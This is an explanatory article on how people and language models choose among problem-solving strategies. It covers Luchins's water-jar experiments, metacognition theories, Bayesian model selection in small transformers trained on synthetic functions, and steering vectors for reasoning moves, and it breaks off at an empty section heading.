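# How language models choose a problem-solving strategy, and how far that ability generalises

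## What counts as choosing a strategy

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A model can usually approach a problem in more than one way. It can answer at once, work through intermediate steps, write a short piece of code, or reuse a method that fitted a similar problem. Strategy selection means using one available strategy rather than another because of something about the problem. Psychologists studied strategy selection in people long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary and several of the experimental designs come from their work.

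In one puzzle with three water jars, jar A holds 23 units, jar B holds 49 and jar C holds 3, and the task is to measure out exactly 20. A solver can fill B and pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), or fill A and pour off enough to fill C once (23 − 3 = 20). The puzzle comes from a set that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set* (Sovansky and Ohlsson, 2016) reprints the set with all its numbers.

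If a solver uses the long formula, B − A − 2C, when the shorter A − C would also work, that alone is almost no evidence about whether it chose between them. It may never have thought of A − C, it may know both formulas and have used the long one from habit, or it may have reasonably judged that using a formula it already had was quicker than searching for a better one. Changing the numbers can test whether the solver is choosing. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 and a target of 100, B − A − 2C works and A − C doesn't. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, A − C gives the right amount, while the long formula gives 42. A solver that chooses between the formulas will switch because the numbers require it, not because the second puzzle came later.

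### Terms for solvers and for models

A strategy is a general procedure for solving a class of problems, such as working backwards from the goal, writing a program, or looking for a non-literal reading of a question. B − A − 2C counts as a (narrow) strategy because it solves a family of jar puzzles, whereas "49 minus 23" is just a step. A solver's repertoire is the set of strategies it can carry out when told to. Defining it this way lets an experimenter distinguish a solver that can't do A − C from one that can but doesn't.

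The selection gap is the accuracy a solver loses by not using the best strategy in its repertoire. If a solver would get 90 out of 100 puzzles right by using its best strategy for each, but gets 70 when it chooses for itself, the gap is 20 points. Closing it would take better choices among the strategies the solver already has, not new ones. Surface cues are a common source of this gap. A surface cue is a feature of wording or format that often accompanies a strategy but doesn't make it the right one. For example, if the last five puzzles with three jars and a target all needed B − A − 2C, "three jars and a target" is a surface cue for that strategy.

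A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, such as a few solved jar puzzles, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

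A problem is out of distribution if it differs from the training data in a way that matters for solving it. Saying that a solver generalises out of distribution means very little unless the writer specifies the difference. For example, using six-digit numbers in Luchins's jar puzzle changes the size of the numbers in the arithmetic, while making jar B leak changes which methods work. A solver could easily handle one of these puzzles and fail at the other.

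### When habit does the choosing

Luchins presented his puzzles in a fixed order. After a warm-up, participants got five practice puzzles that only the long formula, B − A − 2C, solves. Next came two "critical" puzzles, which the short formula also solves; an "extinction" puzzle, which only the short formula solves; and two more critical puzzles. People who had done the practice puzzles tended to keep using the long formula. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports Luchins's finding that one group of college freshmen used it in 77% of their solutions to the first two critical puzzles. Control participants, who skipped the practice, mostly used the short formula. Luchins called this effect Einstellung. The usual English term is mental set, which means persisting with a method that worked before even though the present problem calls for another.

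Luchins regarded this as a kind of blindness, complaining that "the habit masters the individual" in a passage that Psychology Software Tools reprints alongside a computer version of the experiment. Shulman was less sure that the jar puzzles show this. Someone who has just practised the long formula can use it to finish a critical puzzle in a few seconds, and might well take longer to stop and find A − C. On that view, most of the 77% may have been behaving sensibly.

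The extinction puzzle is a better test, because there the long formula gives the wrong amount and no saving of time can excuse it. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students anywhere from none to forty practice puzzles first. Luchins had asserted, without systematic evidence, that practice beyond a single puzzle makes no difference. It makes a large one:

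| Practice puzzles | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way on both critical puzzles, before extinction | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction puzzle | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short way on both critical puzzles, after extinction | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The 81 participants were split across six conditions, so the result for any single condition is weak evidence, but the overall trend is clear. The students who did forty practice puzzles were also the quickest at the long formula (about 18 seconds on their last practice puzzle, against 32 for those who did only one). Shulman's objection therefore has some force for the first two critical puzzles, because practice had made the long formula quick to use. It does not apply to the extinction puzzle, which more than half of the most practised students failed and nearly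 every unpractised student solved.

Did they lack the short method, or fail to use it? A variation of Luchins's bears on this. When Luchins warned practised participants "Don't be blind", over half of them used the short way on the remaining puzzles. No one had taught them anything about jars, so for those people at least the short way was within reach and what had gone wrong was selection. (The remedy was far from reliable. Looking back in 1950, Luchins and a co-author, Edith Luchins, judged their various attempts to prevent or weaken the effect mostly ineffective.)

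A larger working memory does not obviously help, either. Sovansky and Ohlsson measured the working memory of 67 students, roughly how much each could hold in mind at once, and found that those with more of it used the short formula somewhat less (a correlation of −0.28). The evidence is weak, because the difference between the high and low groups was not statistically significant. The researchers' explanation, which is at least plausible, is that remembering a four-step formula from one puzzle to the next takes working memory, and people who can't remember it have to look at the jars afresh.

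### Watching one's own work

A participant who notices that B − A − 2C comes to 42, and drops the formula, is assessing and regulating their own thinking, which psychologists call metacognition. Puzzles about jars don't strictly require it. Applied to a program, the word describes what the system does and does not imply that the system has experiences.

The developmental psychologist John Flavell gave the classic account in 1979. It has four interacting parts: what a person knows about thinking, what they feel while thinking, their goal, and their strategies for reaching it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) rewrites the account as an algorithm that designers of language models might use, which makes the order of events clearer than it is in most summaries. The thinker starts with some knowledge about itself ("I make slips in long subtractions"), the task ("these puzzles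 sometimes have short answers") and strategies ("A − C takes a second to try"). The task produces a feeling of difficulty, and the thinker uses both this feeling and its knowledge to pick a strategy. The strategy produces a result, which produces a further feeling about how things are going, and this leads the thinker to continue or go back. Oh and Gobet point out that Flavell did not specify where these feelings reside while a strategy is running, or how a failure changes what the thinker knows about strategies.

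Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object-level, where the work happens, and a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, and it can start, continue or stop an activity. Control provides no information about the object-level, so it needs monitoring to be effective, but neither guarantees the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" arrangement that has information about a system but no power over it. Similarly, a solver might register that a method is failing and carry on with it.

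Nelson and Narens studied how students memorise material. In their framework, a student has a library of strategies, with estimates of how quickly each strategy will get each kind of item learned. The student judges how well they have learned an item and compares this with the level of mastery the test will require. If it falls short, they pick a strategy from the library, study the item and check again. These judgements can be badly wrong. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students told to study each item until they were sure of a perfect score then recalled 49% of the items.

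### Choosing by predicted payoff

A library that stores a number for each strategy on each kind of item is already most of a theory of choice. The theory also needs a way to fill in the numbers and a way to handle items that don't quite fit any of the stored kinds. The choice must also be quick, because fully analysing the benefits and drawbacks of every strategy would often take longer than solving the problem, and reasoning about how to reason could go on forever.

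In 2017 the cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, offered a solution. A reasoner looks at a few easily perceived features of the problem, f, uses them to predict how each strategy s would do, and picks the s with the highest value of

E[payoff | s, f] − c × E[time | s, f]

where E[…] is an expected value and c is what a unit of time is worth to the reasoner.

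As a made-up example, suppose a direct answer is right 70% of the time and takes 1 second, while stepwise work is right 95% of the time and takes 20 seconds. A right answer scores 1, and each second carries a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 0.01, stepwise work is better, with an expected score of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 against 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69 for the direct answer. If the penalty is 0.02, the direct answer is better, by 0.68 to 0.55. The two are equal at a penalty of about 0.013, where the 25-point gain in accuracy offsets the 19 extra seconds. Now suppose the penalty stays at 0.02 but some problems are harder, so that direct answers to them are right only 20% of the time while stepwise work is as accurate as before. On these problems, the direct answer scores 0.18 and stepwise work still scores 0.55. The reasoner should therefore answer the easier problems directly and use stepwise work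 on the harder ones, which it can do only if some feature in f distinguishes the two kinds.

Effort allocation, or deciding how long to work on a problem, is separate from deciding which strategy to use. Oh and Gobet describe this as the difference between whether to think more and how to think. Answering directly and working stepwise differ in both effort and strategy, so this example is a borderline case. Choosing between B − A − 2C and A − C is much closer to a pure choice of strategy. For a language model, the natural unit for measuring how long it works is the token, the word or piece of a word that it writes at each step.

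The reasoner learns to make these predictions from experience. After each problem, it records the problem's features, the strategy it used, the payoff and the time taken. It learns weights from these records, and its prediction for a new problem is a weighted sum of that problem's features, converted into a probability if the payoff is simply right or wrong. This is a contextual bandit problem, because the reasoner never sees how the other strategies would have done. If it always chose the strategy that looked best, it might never discover a better one. The full model therefore uses Thompson sampling, which draws the weights at random from those that are plausible given its experience, so it sometimes tries strategies it knows little about.

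Earlier theories held that people learn which strategy works best on average, or that they link strategies to ready-made types of problem. Lieder and Griffiths tested these theories against their own feature-based model. They taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers, "cocktail sort", which is fast when a list is short or nearly in order, and "merge sort", which is better for a long list in nearly reverse order. Participants then saw new lists and said which method they would use. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long reversed lists, against 30% of the long lists that were nearly in order and 27% of the short ones. Individually, 83% of participants showed this adaptive pattern, and simulations of the feature-based model showed it 70.5% of the time. The theories based on average success predicted that people would fail to adapt their choices to the list, since cocktail sort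 had been faster on most of the training lists. Simulations of the theory based on ready-made types showed the adaptive pattern at most 59% of the time, and only after Lieder and Griffiths tuned its categories to the experiment.

The training lists had at most 32 numbers and the long test lists had 49 to 64, so people carried their choice of method over to lists longer than any they had practised on. This is a modest out-of-distribution success. The conditions made it easier, because the experimenters supplied both strategies, drilled them step by step, and used lists whose two relevant features are visible at a glance. In Luchins's extinction puzzle, nothing visible shows that a different method is needed, and the most practised students mostly failed to solve it.

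Lieder and Griffiths add that a small neural network could compute all these predictions in a single pass, and a brain could do so in a fraction of a second. Choosing, in their sense, doesn't require deliberating about what to choose. A model may therefore have selected a method even if it starts using it immediately and its chain of thought mentions no alternatives.

### Three claims of rising strength

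Researchers who study language models do not agree on what metacognition in a model would be. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, find no clear definition and a wide variety of uses. Many papers apply the word to a model that rereads its answer and revises it. One group means the ability to judge one's own competence from internal representations. Another speaks of "metacognitive confidence", the model's belief that it knows something, whether or not the thing is true. Closest to strategy selection is a definition by Fleig-Goldstein, which asks that a model keep up its performance by changing strategy as the constraints of the task change, in cases where not changing would hurt, and that the change leave observable signs. A model could pass one of these and flunk the next. It seems more useful to leave the word alone for a moment and separate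 three claims:

1. Different prompts set off different procedures.
2. The procedure fits what the problem requires.
3. The choice draws on monitoring of the model's own performance.

Answers alone are often not enough to show that different prompts set off different procedures. For example, an answer of 20 fits either formula. Written steps help identify the procedure, and so do characteristic errors, such as answering 42 to the extinction puzzle. With a language model, researchers can also examine or change the internal activations. A steering vector is a direction in those activations that makes a behaviour more likely when researchers add it during generation. If adding one reliably turns direct answers into stepwise work, something inside the model governs which of the two happens. Different prompts can set off different procedures even when the solver chooses badly, for example by using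 the long formula on puzzles in blue ink and the short one on puzzles in black.

Fit is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The researcher needs to have the model use each strategy on each problem, then compare those results with how the model does when it chooses for itself. The difference is the selection gap. On ordinary problems, surface cues usually match what the problem requires, so a model that responds only to the cues will appear to choose well. The informative problems are those where the cues and the requirement differ, as in the extinction puzzle. The result also depends on what the study counts as best. In the worked example, a direct answer with a 70% chance of being right was either the correct choice or a mistake, depending on how heavily time was weighted, so an experimenter who scores only accuracy will mark some good choices as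 errors.

A model could pass every test of fit without monitoring its own performance. Training might have given it a fixed table that matches problem features to strategies. The table would have suited the model as it was during training, and the model would keep applying it even if its performance changed. If the solver changes strategy when the problem stays the same but its own performance changes, that is evidence against a fixed table. In the first set of numbers, each second subtracts 0.01 from a strategy's value. If the solver starts making mistakes in long calculations, so that stepwise work is right only 60% of the time, stepwise work is worth 0.40 and the direct answer is still worth 0.69. A solver that monitors its performance should then switch to direct answers, while one that considers only the problem will keep working stepwise despite the errors.

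Asking a model how confident it is can help show that it is choosing a strategy, but only if its confidence predicts its own successes better than the general difficulty of the problem does, and its choices follow its confidence. Otherwise, the model may be monitoring its work without controlling it, a distinction drawn by Nelson and Narens. They treated people's introspective reports the way a student of optics treats a telescope, measuring the distortions rather than assuming the view was accurate. A statement in a chain of thought such as "this approach isn't working" should be tested in the same way, by checking whether it appears when the approach is in fact failing and whether the model then does anything different.

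Monitoring also comes in degrees, and the lowest is easy to reach. Sovansky and Ohlsson wrote a program of about 300 lines that solves the jar puzzles. It usually tries the last formula that worked, checks whether the result matches the target, and searches for another formula if it doesn't. The version with the larger memory shows mental set on the first two critical puzzles, where it uses the long formula 90% of the time. It switches to the short formula after the extinction puzzle, which the long one can't solve. This is monitoring and control of a sort, but the program can detect that a method fails only by running it. It has no estimate beforehand of how well the method will do, whereas Lieder and Griffiths's reasoner learns to predict this.

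## Choosing a method from examples: controlled experiments on small transformers

Lieder and Griffiths taught their volunteers both sorting methods, so they knew which methods the volunteers could use. Nobody can know this about a large language model, because its training text contains too many methods to list. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on number sequences they generate themselves. These models are transformers, the same type of neural network as most large language models. A transformer processes a sequence in layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets a position collect information from other positions.

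A typical sequence has the form x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. It ends with a new x, and the model must predict f(x). If the sequence is 1, 3, 2, 6, 5, the natural answer is 15, because f seems to multiply by three. The next sequence uses a different function, which the model has to work out from the new examples by in-context learning.

The experimenter writes the program that draws the functions. If it draws half of them from straight lines and half from waves, the model learns only those two families from training. The experimenter can also train specialist models, one on lines alone and one on waves alone. Any accuracy that the model trained on both loses relative to the specialists comes from having to choose between families, and this loss is very nearly the selection gap. One drawback is that "strategy" here means only a procedure for fitting one family of functions. The model also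 writes no intermediate steps, so researchers must infer its procedure from its predictions or activations.

### Two ways to build a selector

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that a single transformer can carry out several standard statistical methods and select among them using only the examples. The methods include least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error; ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients; and logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no labels. The proofs construct weights with which each layer performs about one step of gradient descent, which reaches an answer by repeated small corrections. The paper adds the selection in two ways.

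In validation after fitting, the transformer sets some of the examples aside, runs every method on the rest, and measures each method's error on the held-out examples. It then averages the predictions of the methods whose error is within a small margin of the lowest. Once the methods have made their predictions, this comparison takes only three layers.

Ridge regression shows why a transformer might need to choose a method from the examples in its prompt. The best penalty strength is dσ²/N, where d is the number of inputs, N the number of examples and σ the size of the noise. With 20 inputs and 20 examples, that is 0.01 if σ is 0.1 and 0.25 if σ is 0.5. The prompt doesn't include σ, so the transformer tries K candidate penalties and compares them. With enough data, its error exceeds the smallest possible error by at most an amount proportional to the cube root of (log K)/N. Going from two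 candidates to four raises this bound by only about a quarter, but halving the bound takes eight times as many examples.

In testing before fitting, the transformer computes a simple statistic of the examples and picks a method on that basis. For instance, one attention layer can check whether the labels are all 0 or 1. If they are, later layers run logistic regression, and if they are spread over other values, least squares. This is close to Lieder and Griffiths's reasoner, which chooses from a few features visible at a glance. It would choose logistic regression for any set of 0/1 labels, however badly that method went on to fit them. Validation looks more like monitoring, because the choice depends on how each method did on this particular problem. (It also has to run all of them, which the test avoids.)

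Both results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, so Bai and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers on mixtures of tasks, such as regression with classification, or regression with several noise levels. A single transformer came close to the best standard method on two tasks at once. Transformers trained on only one task did well on that task and worse on the other. Ordinary training can therefore produce a selector, but these experiments don't show whether it validates, tests or does something else. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) still listed the mechanism that selects the correct rule as an open question.

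### The Bayesian account

We can work out what an ideal selector would predict without knowing its mechanism. Suppose each training sequence is a series of balls drawn with replacement from one of two urns, chosen with equal probability. Urn A is 80% red and urn B is 20% red. The model is given some of the balls and must predict the chance that the next one is red. That chance is 80% for urn A and 20% for urn B, but the input doesn't include which urn was used. The best prediction is therefore an average of the two, weighted by how probable each urn is given the balls so far.

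Bayes' rule supplies the weights. Multiply each urn's prior, its share of the training sequences, by its likelihood, the probability that this urn would produce the balls observed. Then rescale the results so that they sum to one. The same reasoning applies to any set of known families k:

prediction = Σₖ p(k | examples) × (prediction under family k)

p(k | examples) ∝ p(k) × p(examples | k)

For urns, the prediction under each k is a fixed number, whereas for a family such as straight lines it comes from fitting a line to the examples.

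A red ball is four times as likely to come from urn A as from urn B, so each red ball multiplies the odds on A by 4:

| Red balls seen, with no white | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds, A to B | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| Weight on A | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Predicted chance of red | 50% | 68% | 76% | 79% |

Three examples are enough to make the choice almost certain, but a family that is rare in the training data needs more. If urn A had supplied only 1% of the training sequences, the odds in favour of A after three red balls would be 64 to 99, a weight of just 39%.

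Training pushes a transformer towards this formula because no other predictor has a lower average squared error on sequences from the mixture. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) proved that the weight on the wrong families shrinks exponentially with the number of examples if each example tends to favour the right family. They also trained a GPT-2-type transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. Its predictions followed the formula closely, and after a few examples it was nearly as accurate as a predictor given the correct family from the start. The test functions came from the same mixture as the training functions.

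While the evidence is still thin, the formula averages over the families instead of picking one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a short prompt may fit several families equally well, in which case no algorithm could identify the right one with certainty. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) contrasts this averaging with Bai and colleagues' validation, a different decision rule for the same problem. The difference in accuracy can be small, though, since the ridge regression construction uses validation and still gets close to the Bayesian optimum.

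However, the weights sum to one over the known families, so the calculation cannot conclude that none of them fits. Suppose the balls come from a new urn that is 60% red, and the model sees 60 red and 40 white. Each white ball cancels a red one, leaving 20 reds and odds of 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one, in favour of urn A. The formula then predicts red with a probability of 80%, and further draws will only raise the odds for urn A.

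The data can suggest that neither urn is the source. Urn A should give about 80 red balls in 100, so a count as low as 60 would be extremely unlikely. But that count would be even less likely from urn B, and rescaling the weights keeps only the comparison between the two. A statistician could add a third option, "some other urn", but would have to specify what it predicts. A transformer would have to learn that option in training.

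### Near-perfect selection, and where it broke down

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested whether transformers can choose a method from examples and how far that ability extends. Their main model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, and trained on about a billion sequences. In the first experiments, each function multiplied 20 inputs by 20 coefficients and added the results. In "dense" functions all 20 coefficients were nonzero, and in "sparse" ones only two were.

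Sixteen examples aren't enough to determine 20 unknown coefficients exactly, but a method that assumes the function is sparse, with most coefficients zero, can still do very well if it is and badly if it isn't. The model trained on an even mixture of dense and sparse functions did about as well on each type as a model trained only on that type. The models trained on one type did poorly on the other. Uneven mixtures gave nearly the same result, as long as neither type was too scarce.

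Models with 0.2 million and 1.2 million parameters did clearly worse than the full-sized model on sparse functions, but only the smallest did worse on dense functions.

Yadlowsky and colleagues then tried functions between the two families. With very few or very many non-zero coefficients, the mixed model's predictions were almost identical to those of the matching specialist. With about four non-zero coefficients, its predictions fell between the two specialists' and were at least as accurate. A Bayesian average would behave this way, but the result also raised the more exciting possibility that the model could combine families it knew into new ones.

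To test this, they trained models on straight lines and cosine waves of a single input, then gave them examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave. The model trained on both predicted lines and waves well, and gave reasonable predictions when a sum was mostly one or the other. When both parts contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic and bore little relation to the examples. A model trained only on lines was no better at recovering the function, but its predictions were close to the line of best fit.

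The lack of a "none of these" option explains only part of this failure. These experiments had no noise, so examples from such a sum have zero probability under both families, and the Bayesian formula divides zero by zero. With noise, the formula would give most weight to whichever family fit less badly, and its predictions would be wrong but orderly. But Yadlowsky and colleagues found similar results when they added noise. More likely, a transformer approximates the formula only on the kinds of sequence it trained on, and training hasn't constrained what it does on others.

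A further experiment supports this explanation by testing the models on waves, a family from the training data. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences contained a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The models handled fairly uncommon frequencies well but failed at the extremes, such as frequencies far above 5. Performance depended on how densely training had covered that part of the family, not just on whether the family was in the training data.

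### Adding one combination to the training data

Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning might depend more on what the training data covers than on any general ability to go beyond it. Later experiments mostly support this, but they also show that the coverage need not be complete.

In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model on five families of waves without combining any of them. They trained a second model on the same number of samples, drawn from four of those families and one combination, the sum of sin x and sin 2x. Both models were then tested on sums of waves from all four shared families, which neither had seen in training. With 31 to 40 examples in the prompt, the first model's average squared error was 0.184 and the second's was 0.0007, compared with 0.359 for random guessing.

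The benefit varied across functions. On the sum of sin x and cos x, both models did well and the first was slightly better. Products of waves were harder to learn than sums. On the product of all four waves, a model trained without products did no better than guessing, with an error of about 0.05. Including one product in training reduced the error to 0.010, and including four reduced it to 0.007.

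The model seems to have learned a broader strategy, fitting sums of waves, from one sum in its training data, and then selected that strategy when it suited the examples. On this reading, the model was still choosing among strategies it knew. This makes its set of strategies easier to extend than the 2023 results suggested, although the training data still had to include a relevant example.

### Memorising tasks or learning the general method

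A model trained on a thousand urns could memorise the contents of each one or learn to count the balls drawn. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies when a transformer does each. A memorising predictor applies the Bayesian formula only to the urns in its training set, while a generalising predictor considers every possible urn. With two colours and a uniform prior, the generalising predictor predicts red with probability (red balls drawn + 1)/(all balls drawn + 2). After 60 red balls in 100 draws, a memorising predictor trained only on urns A and B predicts 80% red, as before, while the generalising predictor correctly predicts 61/102, or about 60%.

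Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on predicting draws from urns, on linear regression and on a classification task. They varied the number of distinct tasks in training (task diversity) and how long training lasted. With few tasks, the models ended up close to the memorising predictor, and with many tasks they behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, they generalised early in training and later switched to memorising, losing their ability to handle new tasks. Earlier researchers had called this "transient generalisation".

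It may seem odd that a model would ever learn the general method, since the memoriser almost always predicts the training data better. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Their formula for the log odds of memorising over generalising is

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better the memoriser fits the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The contents of a thousand urns take up a lot of space, whereas the rule for counting balls is equally short for any number of urns. Early in training, N is small, the complexity term dominates and the simpler method wins. As N grows, so does the advantage of fitting the training data, and memorising can overtake. More tasks make ΔK larger and delay the switch, by a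 more than proportional amount.

The formula predicts the transformers' behaviour very well with only three free parameters (α and γ, plus a β that adjusts the complexity term). In linear regression, it accounts for an average of 97% of the variance in their predictions, without access to their weights. Enlarging one component of each layer made the models memorise more, which fits the idea that complexity constrains a larger network less. Bigger models therefore may not always generalise better from the same data. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have only two plausible predictors, that they model behaviour only on sequences from the training tasks, and that compression is a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to implement.

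In this account, the weights on memorising and generalising depend on the training run, not on the prompt. A model that has come to memorise therefore doesn't switch to counting when the prompt comes from an unfamiliar urn. It still uses the prompt to choose among the urns it memorised in training.

### How much of the task space training must cover

Having many training tasks may not be enough if they are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how widely the training tasks were spread. Each task was a linear function whose ten coefficients gave a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The transformers were trained only on points within a certain angle of one pole, then tested on the whole sphere. When the angle was less than about 120°, they were accurate inside the training region and less accurate outside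 it. Above that angle, they were about equally accurate everywhere, including at the opposite pole.

This is less dramatic than it may sound, because in ten dimensions the region within 120° of a pole already covers about 94% of the sphere, so the model only had to fill in the small remainder. But the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the region covers only 75% of the sphere. Models trained within 45°, which in ten dimensions is less than 1% of the sphere, also showed some ability outside their region.

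These results complicate the argument about "none of these". An ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the training region can never infer a point outside it. Far from the region, Goddard and colleagues' transformers did better than this predictor because they had not learned its formula exactly, and their errors happened to bring them closer to a more general method. So a transformer isn't strictly bound by the formula's limits. With few examples, the models trained on a narrow region also beat ordinary least squares on tasks from that region, because they had learned what to expect there.

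Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, varying both the spread of the training tasks and their number, from 4 to 2,048. Some models learned only their training tasks, and others generalised within the training region. Models generalised to the whole sphere only when there were enough tasks and they were spread widely enough.

Goddard and colleagues attribute these transformers' success, where Yadlowsky and colleagues' model failed, to the type of shift. All of Goddard and colleagues' tasks are linear, so one method solves both the familiar and the unfamiliar ones, and the model only has to apply it more widely. The sum of a line and a wave is a different kind of function and needs a different method. Both cases are called "out of distribution", but the models generalised to the unfamiliar linear tasks and mostly failed to generalise to the sums.

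Even for linear functions, accurate predictions do not show that a transformer has learned least squares, which works for any inputs that determine the function. According to *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers reliably predict well on inputs drawn from the training distribution but systematically fail on arbitrary inputs. A model may have learned an approximation that matches least squares on inputs like those in training but gives different predictions on others.

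### Separate circuits for recognising and for working out

A model's predictions alone don't show whether memorising and generalising are two settings of one mechanism or two separate mechanisms. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) investigates this question in two-layer transformers. The sequences came from Markov chains, which move among ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The researchers traced the computation by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed.

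Models that generalised used an induction head, a circuit that spans both layers. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts the next state from what followed them. If the current state is 7, and 7 led to 2 in three of its four earlier appearances, the circuit gives 2 a high probability. This works for any chain, including new ones, but the sequence must be long enough to provide transitions to count.

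Models that memorised used a different circuit. It averages information about neighbouring pairs of states across the whole sequence into a single vector, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. A later component combines this vector with the current state and looks up the probabilities for the chain. When the researchers took the task vector from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence of chain A, the model predicted as if the sequence came from chain B. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a model stores its choice in an identifiable place. The vector seems to encode the probability of each known chain, corresponding to the weights p(k | examples), rather than the transition probabilities themselves. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that internal activations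 carry the Bayesian weights over memorised tasks.

The circuit a model ended up with depended on the number of chains in training. Below about 94 chains, the model went straight to memorising. Gibson and colleagues show that this threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head forms at about the same time regardless. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorising by giving the model the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold. So a model can fail to learn the general method merely because it learns another method first.

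Above the threshold, the models generalised first and could later switch to memorising. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence mathematically for a simple model of documents and topics, in which the general phase lasts longer when the topics are more diverse. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even at high diversity, but Gibson and colleagues estimate that their transformer would never memorise with more than about 7,000 chains, because it lacks the capacity to store and look up so many. They extrapolated this figure from how the time to memorise grows. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains that models had memorised, gives about 5,000.

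### From number sequences to language

The experiments on small transformers support Lieder and Griffiths's point that a network can choose a method in a single pass, without deliberating. Large language models have the same basic architecture, so they could in principle do this too. But experiments on urns and waves can't establish whether they do it for strategies such as working backwards.

Yadlowsky and colleagues were cautious about connecting their results to large language models. They tried training a version of their model on tokens by sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a word, but it barely learned anything. They also point out that task families, and combinations of them, have no clear definition in natural language. Without a list of families and their shares of the training text, nobody can compute the Bayesian prediction for a large language model and check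 the model against it, so researchers disagree about how far training coverage limits large models.

Some of the pattern reappears in language models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, a Meta language model that had already trained on a very large amount of text, to fit functions. It failed on new combinations of functions unless the fine-tuning had included a few other combinations. They also trained two versions of the earlier Llama 2 to call software tools, one on single tools only and the other also on combinations, though not the ones in the test. With 16 examples of combined calls in the prompt, the single-tool version scored 26.3% on tasks that needed several tools, and the other version scored 32.0%. Without examples, the scores were 24.1% and 29.0%. Most of the advantage was therefore present before in-context learning began, so the result supports the value of varied training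 more than it supports any particular account of how models select a method from examples.

Gibson and colleagues' two circuits may also have counterparts in large language models. Other researchers had already found induction heads in these models, as well as vectors that seem to represent the task at hand. The small transformers show how a network could build such a vector from its context. Gibson and colleagues say no one had yet located a circuit that does this in a large model.

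The biggest difference is that the small transformers must predict immediately, while a language model can write out steps first. If the examples fit none of their methods, the small transformers cannot try one, look at the result and start again. A language model that writes out its steps could test a method on the examples it has, much as in Bai and colleagues' validation, and could also reject every method it has tried.

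## How strategies are stored and triggered inside a language model

To use the right method on a problem, a solver needs both a mechanism that can carry out the method and something that triggers it. Many of Luchins's practised participants could carry out the right method, but the problem didn't trigger it. In Gibson and colleagues' small transformers, the mechanism and the trigger were separate, and swapping the task vector changed which method the model used without changing the mechanisms that carry out the methods.

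Experimenters can make similar changes in a large language model. At each token, the model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations, which each layer updates. To make a steering vector for backtracking (dropping the current approach and trying another), researchers can average the activations at places where the model backtracks, then subtract the average over all its text. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the steering vector would be (2, 0), and adding it to the activations would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged.

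In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) computed such vectors for three "distilled" models, which had learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The models worked through 500 tasks, from formal logic to lateral-thinking puzzles, and another language model labelled the role of each sentence in their reasoning. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Vectors for expressing uncertainty and for testing an example worked the same way. So a single direction can influence when a reasoning move happens. But these models already had both the moves and the triggers, and the experiment doesn't show which of them the imitation training had supplied.

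### A base model on borrowed timing

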